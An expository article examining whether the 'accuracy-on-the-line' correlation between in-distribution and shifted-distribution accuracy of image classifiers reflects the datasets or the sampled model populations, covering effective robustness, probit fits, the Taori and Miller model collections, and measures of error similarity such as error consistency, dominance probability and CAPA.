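# Whether accuracy-on-the-line reflects datasets or the models sampled

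## What the scatter plots show and what is in dispute

Accuracy-on-the-line is a pattern in the test results of machine-learning models, especially image classifiers, which assign labels such as "dog" or "truck" to pictures. Researchers measure the accuracy of many classifiers on two sets of pictures. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct labels on held-out pictures from the distribution treated as the training distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct labels on pictures from a shifted distribution, such as pictures from a later year, a different hospital, or a camera in a new place. Each model is one point on a scatter plot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. After a suitable change of scale, the points often lie close to a rising straight line, even when most of the models do much worse on the shifted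 pictures.

People use the line in two ways. Someone choosing a model for unfamiliar data can pick the one with the highest ID accuracy and expect it to do best on that data too. Someone who claims to have made a model more robust has to show that its OOD accuracy is higher than the line predicts, since a model can gain OOD accuracy just by getting better at the task. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes both uses and says they depend on the line holding for the shifts and models at hand, which it does not always do. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for testing robustness to changes in where data come from, calls the line a useful heuristic for choosing models but reports no strong correlation in its own test, which compared accuracy on the worst-served group across five training runs. Five runs that differ in their random seed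 give little basis for any conclusion about a line, so this result may also reflect the models sampled.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) first found the regularity in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, which tested whether years of tuning against the same test pictures had inflated reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures. They repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could, using the same larger sources and labelling instructions, to produce 2,000 new test pictures for CIFAR-10 (now called CIFAR-10.1) and 10,000 for ImageNet (now called ImageNetV2). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models barely changed, and a straight line fit the results well. New accuracy was about 1.69 times the old minus 72.7 points for CIFAR-10, and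 1.11 times the old minus 20.2 points for ImageNet. A slope above 1 means that the better models lost less, whereas overfitting to the old test pictures should have made later gains shrink on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop mainly to the new pictures being slightly harder.

### Making one plot

The points on the plot come from a model population, which is a set of trained models together with the rule used to choose them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it labels the training pictures mostly correctly. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one moment of training, so a single training run can supply many points. In the simplest case, each model starts from random weights and learns only from in-distribution (ID) training data. Pretraining means training beforehand on a different, usually larger, dataset. Fine-tuning then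 continues from the pretrained weights on the task's own training data, while a zero-shot model skips that step. For instance, Miller and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 pictures to models trained only on ImageNet and restricted the answers to the matching classes. The term "in-distribution" is ambiguous for such models because they have learned from a third body of data, but Miller and colleagues still use it for the task's own training distribution.

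Next the researcher runs every model on both test sets. The size of the test sets limits the precision of each measured accuracy. According to Recht and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy measured on 10,000 pictures extends at most about one percentage point either way.

Raw accuracies cannot follow a sloping line indefinitely, because they stop at 0 and 100%. For example, a program that guesses at random among the ten CIFAR-10 classes gets about 10% on either test set, but the formula above gives it an OOD accuracy of about −56%. The usual remedy is the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p by Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a percentage point near 100% takes up much more of the scale than one near 50%. The logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)),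 has a similar effect. Both Recht and colleagues and Miller and colleagues found that their lines fitted better after the transformation.

Finally, the researcher fits a straight line to the transformed points and reports R-squared, the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means every point lies on the line. Miller and colleagues report 0.995 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1, from a testbed of more than a thousand models.

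R-squared depends on how widely the sampled models are spread along the line as well as on how closely they follow it. If models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, and the line's predictions for them have a standard deviation of 0.5, R-squared is 0.99. With the same scatter but a narrower population, whose predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.05, R-squared falls to 0.50. A high R-squared may therefore be due as much to the inclusion of some very weak models as to the shift.

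### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used the line as a baseline for measuring robustness. Its motivating example compares a model that scores 80% ID and 75% OOD with one that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first, so calling it more robust seems wrong. Because ID accuracy acts as a confounder here, a measure of robustness should test whether a model does better on the shifted data than expected from its ID accuracy.

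The expectation comes from a baseline line, fitted to a chosen set of reference models. Write β(x) for the OOD accuracy that this line predicts at ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

In a hypothetical example, the baseline line has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3 on the probit scale. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. The line predicts a probit value of 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.85 on the shifted data, and Φ(0.85) gives an accuracy of about 80.3%. If the model scores 84% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is about 3.7 percentage points.

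Everything in that figure except the 90 and the 84 came from the reference models. If a different reference set had produced an intercept of −0.2, the predicted accuracy would have been 83.0% and the same model would have had an effective robustness of 1 point. The choice of baseline models therefore matters a great deal. Taori and colleagues include only what they call standard models, which have no feature designed for robustness and no training data beyond the usual ImageNet set, and they fit the line on the logit scale. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses the probit scale and models trained from scratch on the reference dataset. Its baseline set changes from one experiment to the next, after a check that each set forms a strong linear trend. Both approaches are reasonable, but effective robustness figures computed from different baselines are not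 directly comparable.

Making a model worse can also give it positive effective robustness. Take a ten-class model that lies exactly on the invented line, at 90% ID and 80.3% OOD, and make it answer at random half the time. Its accuracies fall to 50% and about 45.2%. The line predicts only 38.2% OOD at 50% ID, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of 7 points. Miller and colleagues point out this construction. It works because mixing in random answers moves a model along a straight path in raw accuracies, which is a curve on the probit scale. Taori and colleagues guard against such cases by also measuring relative robustness, the OOD accuracy after an intervention minus the OOD accuracy before it, which here is about −35 points.

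### Three claims about where the line comes from

A trend is a property of a dataset pair together with a model population, and Miller and colleagues give a definition that makes the dependence explicit. Take two distributions D and D′, a family of models M, and a fixed increasing curve γ that converts ID accuracy into OOD accuracy. The pair and the family have the α-approximate correlation property if

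|γ(acc_D(f)) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ α for every model f in M.

When γ is the baseline line, this means that every model in the family has an effective robustness between −α and α. Miller and colleagues conjecture that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 have the property with α equal to one percentage point. They limit the conjecture to models trained on CIFAR-10 alone in the ordinary way, by minimising average error. Adding models to M can make a true statement of this kind false, even if the images stay the same.

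So when a paper reports a line, at least three explanations are open:

- The shift puts nearly all models on a line, however their makers designed and trained them.
- The shift does this only for models trained in similar ways.
- The line appears because the plot leaves out models that lie elsewhere.

A toy model from Recht and colleagues best illustrates how a shift alone could produce the line. Every picture has a difficulty τ, every model has a skill s, and the model labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on that set is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). The probit transform removes the outer Φ, leaving a quantity linear in s. Eliminating s between two test sets gives a straight line with slope √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and intercept (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1), where the subscripts 1 and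 2 mark the original and the new test set. Both constants depend only on the pictures. In this model, the invented line above, with its slope below 1 and its negative intercept, describes a shifted set whose pictures are harder on average and more varied in difficulty.

But the derivation also assumes that the same pictures are hard for every model and that a single number captures all the differences between models. It gives no reason to expect a model that has trouble with different pictures to fall on the line. Recht and colleagues say the toy model should not be taken as the true explanation, and another remark in their paper better fits the explanation from similar training. They observe that the standard workflow yields only models trained with closely related algorithms on one fixed training set, and that the number of really different models it produces may be small. They offered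 this as a possible reason why overfitting had not occurred, but it would work equally well as a reason why the points line up.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, and attributes their absence from earlier work to "biased sampling of models". Much of the disagreement is about which models belong in the plot. The half-random classifier shows that some models off the line always exist, so "nearly all models" cannot mean every program one could write. Miller and colleagues would like to say "all useful models trained only on in-distribution data", but they concede that they have no satisfying way to make that precise.

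Experiments can still narrow the possible explanations by holding either the models or the data fixed. If the models stay the same and the shift changes, any change in the pattern must come from the data. Miller and colleagues tested a collection of CIFAR-10 models on two kinds of noise. When they added noise of equal strength in every direction to the test pictures, R-squared was 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 pictures, so that it varied in the ways the pictures vary, R-squared rose to 0.93. A population of models that forms a good line on one shift therefore need not form one on another, and similar training cannot be the whole explanation. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidate pictures, selecting them by how readily annotators had matched each picture to its label. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below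 the original to 2.1 points above it, and the models formed a good line on all three.

However, researchers choose the shifted test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging over dissimilar out-of-distribution examples can produce a positive correlation that does not hold for some of them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the line to test sets that lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to contain. On either account, the line comes from the data people happened to collect or pool, and it would be a poor guide to other shifts.

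The opposite comparison keeps the shift and changes the models. If models with quite different training stay on the old line, there is stronger evidence that the shift alone causes it. If they leave the line, the shift can't be the sole cause for this pair of datasets, as happened when the zero-shot ImageNet models tested by Miller and colleagues departed from the CIFAR-10 trend. Departures that follow a difference in training data or method suggest that the line holds only among similarly trained models. If the models off the line were trained like those on it, and were missing only because the plot was limited to final checkpoints or high scorers, the selection rule is the more likely explanation for the line.

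## Assembling a sample of models trained on one dataset

Much of the early evidence for the line comes from two collections of models. Taori and colleagues assembled one in 2020, mostly from published networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues built a larger one in 2021 and trained most of its models themselves. Published networks reflect what people thought worth releasing, whereas researchers who train their own models can change one setting at a time and see how the model's position on the plot changes.

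### The two collections

The 2020 collection has 204 models, which Taori and colleagues tested under 213 conditions, including new photographs, video frames and artificially damaged pictures. They describe 78 models as standard, 86 as having a robustness intervention and 30 as trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set. The interventions include training on adversarial examples (pictures altered slightly to fool the model), distorting the training pictures in special ways, and modifying the architecture. The three counts add up to 194, but the appendix labels 88 models as standard, so the other ten apparently belong to that group. Eight of the 88 are networks trained on reduced versions of ImageNet for a separate experiment, which may explain most of the difference.

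The 88 standard models that determine the baseline are less varied than their number suggests. All are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. Twenty are versions of one design, ResNet-50, and another 16 belong to the EfficientNet family. Deciding which models were standard also took some judgement. Taori and colleagues count EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image distortions, as standard, but they class ResNet-50s trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images, as robustness interventions. Another reasonable classification could give a slightly different baseline.

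The 2021 collection contains 3,145 fully trained models for four training sets: 1,895 for CIFAR-10, 592 for satellite images (FMoW-WILDS), 461 for images of tissue from breast cancer patients (Camelyon17-WILDS) and 197 for photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam-WILDS). Miller and colleagues also extended the ImageNet collection and added some networks that estimate the position and orientation of objects (YCB-Objects).

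Most of their neural networks are again convolutional, but they also included older methods that work directly on pixel values. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new picture using the labels of the most similar training pictures. Kernel machines compute a boundary between classes from similarities between pictures, and random forests combine the votes of many decision trees. These methods share little with a deep network except the training data, so including them gives a much better test of whether the line comes from similar designs.

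The table shows the fits that Miller and colleagues present as examples of the line, with R-squared on the probit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (new collection) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (second new collection) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (pictures from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (pictures from ImageNet) | 456 | 0.995 |
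| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The number of models differs between rows, even among the CIFAR-10 rows, so a small difference in R-squared may come from the models as well as the images. On the satellite data, Miller and colleagues left out models with less than 10% ID accuracy to reduce noise. The wildlife value of 0.536 is hard to interpret because the task is scored by macro F1, which weights every species equally, and many species have ten or fewer test images, so measurement error alone could scatter the points a good deal.

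### Training changes that leave the line in place

Miller and colleagues also varied the training settings systematically to see whether this would move models off the line already fitted to the main collection. They used three kinds of model, with low, moderate and high accuracy: ridge regression (a linear method), a random-features model (which classifies pictures using randomly chosen features) and ResNets. Their main example is the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2.

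They began with hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. For the ResNets, they varied the depth from 18 to 101 layers, the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.00001 to 10, and the penalty on large weights over ten orders of magnitude. To vary training duration, they tested ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data. To vary the training-set size, they drew random subsets of between 1,000 and 40,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, with equal numbers from each class. In all three experiments, the models stayed on the existing line with an R-squared of 0.99. A ResNet trained on 1,000 pictures is much less accurate than one trained on all 50,000, but its OOD accuracy falls by about as much as the line predicts.

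The same experiments gave similar results on CINIC-10 and artificial fog. On the satellite data, R-squared was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region.

In the main plot, ridge regression and fully trained ResNets differ so much in accuracy that they occupy different parts of the line. One line might therefore fit all the models fairly well even if each kind followed a slightly different trend. Early ResNet checkpoints and ResNets trained on few images are about as accurate as the weaker models, which allows a direct comparison, and they still fall on the common line.

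An R-squared of 0.99 still leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, so the typical distance from the line is a tenth of the overall spread. If the transformed OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.8, the typical distance is 0.08, or about 1.4 percentage points for a model with 90% OOD accuracy and 3.2 points for one with 50%. Some of this distance is measurement error. CIFAR-10.2 has only 2,000 test images, so the 95% interval for an accuracy of 80% extends about 1.8 points either way.

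A change in architecture that shifted OOD accuracy by a point or two could therefore go unnoticed in such a plot. Effects of that size are not negligible in this field. Taori and colleagues report effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points on ImageNetV2 for several of their best models trained on extra data.

Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on different amounts of data. They cut the number of ImageNet images per class by factors of 2 to 32. Separately, they reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125, and tested all of these models on the 125 classes they had in common. Both changes affected accuracy, but neither affected effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

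This result is a little puzzling, since some models trained on far more data than ImageNet contains do lie above the line. Taori and colleagues suggest that random subsets may poorly reflect how datasets grow, or that extra data may help only beyond the size of ImageNet. The first explanation seems plausible, because a random half of ImageNet contains the same mix of pictures as the whole, so a model trained on it sees fewer examples of the same kinds. The experiments with random subsets show that the quantity of data can change without moving the line, but they don't test the effect of changing its source.

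### The same models under a different shift

The invariance experiments change the models while keeping the datasets fixed. The opposite experiment keeps the trained weights and replaces the OOD test set, so each model's ID accuracy stays the same and its point on the plot can only move up or down. Because the models are the same in both plots, this experiment provides the strongest kind of evidence that the dataset pair matters.

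The clearest example is the noise experiment by Miller and colleagues. The accuracies of their CIFAR-10 models fell close to a line only when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as a simple theory had predicted.

Consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and suppose that the features of a picture follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx, where x is the list of features. Its ID accuracy satisfies

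Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ).

Noise with variance s² in every direction changes the covariance to Σ + s²I, where I is the identity matrix. The OOD accuracy then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) / √(1 + s²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ).

The divisor generally depends on θ, so two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have different OOD accuracies. If the noise instead has covariance cΣ, the divisor is √(1 + c) for every classifier, so on the probit scale they all lie on a line through the origin with slope 1/√(1 + c).

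For example, suppose a picture has two independent features. The first has a mean of ±1.28 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of ±0.128 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses only one of these features has 90% ID accuracy, whichever feature it uses. Noise with variance 0.25 in every direction lowers accuracy to 87.4% for the classifier that uses the first feature and to 59.9% for the one that uses the second, because the noise is large relative to the second feature. Under matched noise with c = 0.25, both classifiers score 87.4%.

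In this theory, whether the points form a line still depends on which models are sampled. If every sampled classifier relied only on features with the same variance, noise of equal strength in every direction would lower all their probit values by the same factor, and the points would form a line. A shift breaks the line only if it affects something on which the sampled models differ. A different set of models might therefore have formed a line under both kinds of noise.

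Part of the gap between the two R-squared values, 0.44 and 0.93, may also come from a difference in the spread of OOD accuracies. Miller and colleagues used noise of similar magnitude in the two tests, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

They also prove a result for shifts that move the average picture of each class. In this version the features have the same variance σ² in every direction. The shift multiplies the class mean by α and the standard deviation by γ, then adds a displacement of length β in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen independently of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

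|Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d),

where d is the number of features. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights of any given classifier, so the displacement hardly affects its predictions. In the simulation that Miller and colleagues ran, d was 100,000, σ about 0.032, α 0.7, β 0.5 and γ 1. With 95% probability, a classifier is then within about 0.14 probit units of a line with slope 0.7.

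The linear relationship is guaranteed only if the independence condition holds. Someone who knows a classifier's weights can choose a displacement that harms that classifier in particular, and the relationship then fails. Pretraining data may also contain information about the shift, and the guarantee then doesn't apply to the pretrained model.

Natural test sets show similar differences. When Taori and colleagues fitted lines to their standard models, R-squared was 1.00 after rounding on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes and poses. It was 0.95 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, which are both collections of video frames. Taori and colleagues suggest that the YTBB categories match those of ImageNet poorly and that the video test sets are small. Size is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower value on YTBB-Robust, since it has 2,530 pictures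 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust has only 1,109. On ImageNet-A, which contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, the models form a bent curve.

Miller and colleagues later added very weak classical models to the same plots. These models fell fairly close to the line for standard networks on ImageNetV2, but the line predicted their accuracy less well on ObjectNet and YTBB-Robust. A line fitted to good networks may therefore predict the accuracy of weak models under one shift but not another.

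### Tissue from a new hospital

In the 2021 collection, the linear trend fails most strikingly on Camelyon17-WILDS. The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The training and ID test patches come from three hospitals, and the OOD patches come from another hospital with different staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance level) to 95%.

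Random variation between training runs does not explain the spread. R-squared was 0.40 for single runs and 0.39 after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs. If the spread had come only from random variation, averaging should have removed much of it. Someone choosing among these models by ID accuracy would have had little idea which ones would work at the new hospital.

This result is less clean evidence about the shift than the noise experiment, because Miller and colleagues had to train new models on tissue patches. The training recipe also had a large effect. When they stopped each run according to its accuracy on held-out ID patches, R-squared for the averaged runs rose from 0.39 to 0.77. Stopping according to a separate OOD validation set raised it only to 0.46. Miller and colleagues have no explanation for this.

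They also randomly changed the colours of the training patches to imitate differences between hospitals. R-squared was 0.77 for single runs and 0.95 for averaged runs. All the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether less accurate ones would follow the same trend. Still, for the same dataset pair, the strength of the correlation depended heavily on how the models were trained. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* later reported an inverse correlation on this hospital data.

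The test set may be part of the problem, because even a large one can produce a scattered plot if it contains few independent examples. This one has 85,054 OOD patches, but they come from only ten slides, so many closely resemble each other. Miller and colleagues imitated this with a version of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 that contained only airplanes and cats. They took a few pictures from each class and filled the test sets with altered copies. With only one or two distinct pictures per class, the line fitted very poorly. R-squared rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as they used more distinct pictures. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit less, and R-squared was still 0.89 with two distinct training pictures per class.

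The choice of ID test set can have a similar effect. In the first version of iWildCam-WILDS, training and ID test pictures could come from the same burst of photographs, so the ID test set contained near-copies of training pictures. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker correlation with this version than with a later one that separated the pictures by date, although the OOD pictures came from new cameras in both. With the first version, the fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but very different OOD scores, so they formed an almost vertical streak. Some training settings also differed between the two comparisons, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. Such a streak is a reason to check for overlap between the training and ID test data before concluding that the models differ in robustness.

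The strength of a shift can affect accuracy more than small differences between models do. In the five training runs reported in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, accuracy on the worst-served group changed steadily with the relation between labels and data sources in the test set, and was generally higher when that relation was closer to the one in the training data.

### What the samples held nearly constant

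The main comparisons used models trained on one dataset or on random subsets of it. Most of the deep networks were trained in the standard way, by minimising average error on the training images. They used published architectures, many from the same few code libraries. Except where they note otherwise, Miller and colleagues trained every neural network on the satellite data for 50 passes with the same optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), learning rate and weight penalty.

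Nobody searched these populations for models with equal ID accuracy and different OOD behaviour. Researchers usually publish an architecture because it does well on the standard test, and they have little reason to publish one that reaches the same accuracy by relying on unusual features. A plot of a thousand such models can therefore give a precise line for familiar designs but only weak evidence about designs nobody tried. The older methods make this concern less serious, but they were trained on the same images, and their training did not reward unusual solutions.

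The 86 models with robustness interventions partly test a wider range of training methods. Taori and colleagues found that, on most of the natural dataset shifts, these models stayed close to the line or gained only a little. But when the OOD score depended on the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, networks trained on adversarial examples had average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s usually had lower OOD accuracy than the ordinary network, so this gain was not necessarily useful. Still, the results show that an unusual training method can appear to make no difference under one shift and move models off the line under another.

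The two collections therefore suggest that, for several dataset pairs, varying the architecture, ordinary training settings and quantity of data doesn't move the line much. They don't establish that the line would hold with new sources of training data, a deliberate search for unusual solutions, or a training method that treats some features differently. A line found for one dataset pair would also need testing before anyone applied it to another.

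### Newer architectures

Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn relations between them, have become much more common since Taori and colleagues assembled their collection. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradual changes to the appearance of pictures, still shows a correlation between ID and OOD accuracy among more recent classifiers. It also compares models of different sizes within DeiT3, a family of vision transformers. The larger models had higher ID and OOD accuracy, but after controlling for ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358. At a given ID accuracy, larger models were therefore no more robust, and may have been slightly less so. This agrees with the earlier finding that changing a network's size mostly moves it along the line, although one family of models is a narrow sample.

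*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compares many transformer architectures and reports that high ID accuracy is not a very good indicator of OOD accuracy. The architectures' ID accuracies spanned 1.39 percentage points on average, while their OOD accuracies spanned 3.80 points on average and as much as 11.85 points in some cases.

This is consistent with the earlier plots because the range of ID accuracy is very narrow. If each extra point of ID accuracy came with about one extra point of OOD accuracy, the 1.39-point ID range would account for only about 1.4 points of the 3.80-point OOD range. The remaining spread would hardly be visible in a plot whose models range from ridge regression to the best ResNets, and R-squared could still be 0.99. A range also tends to grow with the number of architectures compared, because it depends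 only on the highest and lowest values, and measurement error adds to it.

Even so, a few percentage points can matter when choosing between good models. A line fitted to a very wide range of models can correctly predict that a strong network will beat a weak one on the shifted data, but help little in choosing between two transformers whose ID accuracies differ by half a point. For that decision, researchers should plot many models with nearly the same ID accuracy and report their distances from the line in percentage points as well as R-squared.

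## Measuring how alike the sampled models are

Many of the models in a plot of a thousand may make nearly the same mistakes, so the plot may contain fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence. A thousand copies of one network would all land on the same point and would not show where a different network would fall. Real collections are more varied, but even weak dependence between models matters a lot. If the deviations of n models from a line have equal variance and any two of them have correlation r, their average is as uncertain as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) uncorrelated deviations. With n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, that is about ten.

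Researchers can't determine r from a single plot, because it describes how the deviations would vary together from one shift to another. They can measure how often models make mistakes on the same pictures, but that requires each model's answer to every test picture, and many published results give only overall accuracy.

### Agreement, error consistency and dominance

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of pictures to which two models give the same label. Observed overlap is the share of pictures on which both models are right or both are wrong, so it also counts two different wrong labels as a match.

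Both measures tend to be high for accurate models, even if the models have nothing else in common. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two observers with 95% accuracy and independent errors still overlap on 90.5% of pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. For two models with accuracies μ₁ and μ₂, the overlap expected by chance is

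c_exp = μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂),

and error consistency is the observed excess divided by the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models each get 10 pictures wrong out of 100, and 7 of those pictures are the same. The models are then both right or both wrong on 94 pictures, compared with 82 expected by chance, so κ = 0.12/0.18 = 0.67. If their errors were independent, they would share one mistake on average, which would give κ = 0.

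When the two accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. For example, a model with 90% accuracy might get right every picture that a 60% model gets right. The overlap is then only 70%, compared with 58% expected by chance, so κ is just 0.29 even though the weaker model has no strengths of its own.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, use a measure that avoids this difficulty. Their dominance probability is the chance that the weaker model is right on a picture and the stronger one is wrong. When it is 0, as in the example just given, they say that the stronger model dominates the weaker one. If D is the dominance probability and the models' accuracies are μ₁ ≤ μ₂, the observed overlap equals 1 − (μ₂ − μ₁) − 2D.

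A low dominance probability D also has to be compared with the value expected by chance. If the models' errors were independent, D would be μ₁(1 − μ₂), which is 17% for models with accuracies of 75% and 77% but 4.7% for models with accuracies of 93% and 95%. A value of 4% is therefore strong evidence of similarity for the first pair and very weak evidence for the second.

### How alike trained models are

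Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with one another and with people, using silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were, regardless of architecture. CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50. A group of models can therefore be less varied than its range of architectures suggests.

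The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had collected were also alike. Mania and Sra examined 66 of them and found that every dominance probability was below 9% and 76% were below 5%. They also cite earlier work in which the overlap between ImageNet models was about 25 percentage points higher than independent errors would produce. For 30 CIFAR-10 models, every dominance probability was below 8% and most were 4% or lower. The CIFAR-10 figures are less informative if the models are very accurate, because the probabilities would then be low even if the models' errors were independent.

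None of these measures shows why models make the same mistakes. In the toy model from Recht and colleagues, each picture has one difficulty that applies to every model, and this assumption produces both shared errors and a line. The shared difficulty could come from the pictures themselves, some of which may be blurred or badly labelled, or from similar training that makes the same pictures hard for every model.

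People provide a partial check, since a picture that is hard in itself should be hard for them too. Geirhos and colleagues found that consistency between people and networks was close to zero on the line drawings and the pictures with conflicting textures, although people were fairly consistent with one another. Much of what made these pictures hard for the networks was therefore particular to networks. This may be less true of ordinary photographs and newer models. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on web pictures, reports consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on a different set of distorted pictures.

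People also depart from the accuracy line. Miller and colleagues note that human accuracy is similar on CIFAR-10 and its reproductions, whereas networks are less accurate on the reproductions. This fits the idea that the line depends on shared mistakes, but people differ from networks in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA, a more detailed measure for language models. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that a model assigns to each answer. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over questions. Chance agreement assumes that each model spreads the probability it doesn't put on the correct answer evenly over the wrong options.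 If two models each put an average probability of 60% on the correct answer and every question has ten options, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/9 = 37.8%. CAPA then rescales the excess over chance in the same way as κ.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that models derived from one another would not inflate the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to make models diverse.

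All 130 models date from before February 2025, so the result applies to an earlier generation. If it still holds, plotting only the best models would reduce the sample's diversity as well as its range of accuracy.

### Two conditions for a near-linear trend

Mania and Sra show how shared mistakes can lead to a line. Their ordering condition requires every pair of models to have a dominance probability of at most some small number ζ on the ID data. When ζ = 0, each model correctly classifies every example that any weaker model does.

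Their closeness condition limits how much the shift can change the patterns of right and wrong answers. Three models can produce eight such patterns on a picture. Mania and Sra ignore the two in which all three models are right or all three are wrong, because a change in how common these are moves all three points up or down equally. For each of the other six, let p be the share of ID pictures that produce the pattern and q the share of OOD pictures. The condition is

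(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂.

If δ₁, δ₂, ν₁ and ν₂ are small, each pattern is about as common after the shift as before.

The table below uses invented data to show why ordering alone isn't enough. Models A, B and C label four kinds of picture, and the last three columns give the number of each kind in test sets of 100 pictures.

| Kind of picture | A | B | C | Original | Even shift | Uneven shift |
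|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | right | right | right | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Cluttered | wrong | right | right | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| Dark | wrong | wrong | right | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| Blurred | wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | 26 | 18 |

On the original set, A, B and C score 60%, 75% and 90%. Under the even shift they score 50%, 62% and 74%, which lie exactly on a line when plotted against the original scores. Under the uneven shift they score 50%, 80% and 82%. A line through A and C predicts 66% for B, 14 points below its actual score, even though the models are perfectly ordered on all three sets.

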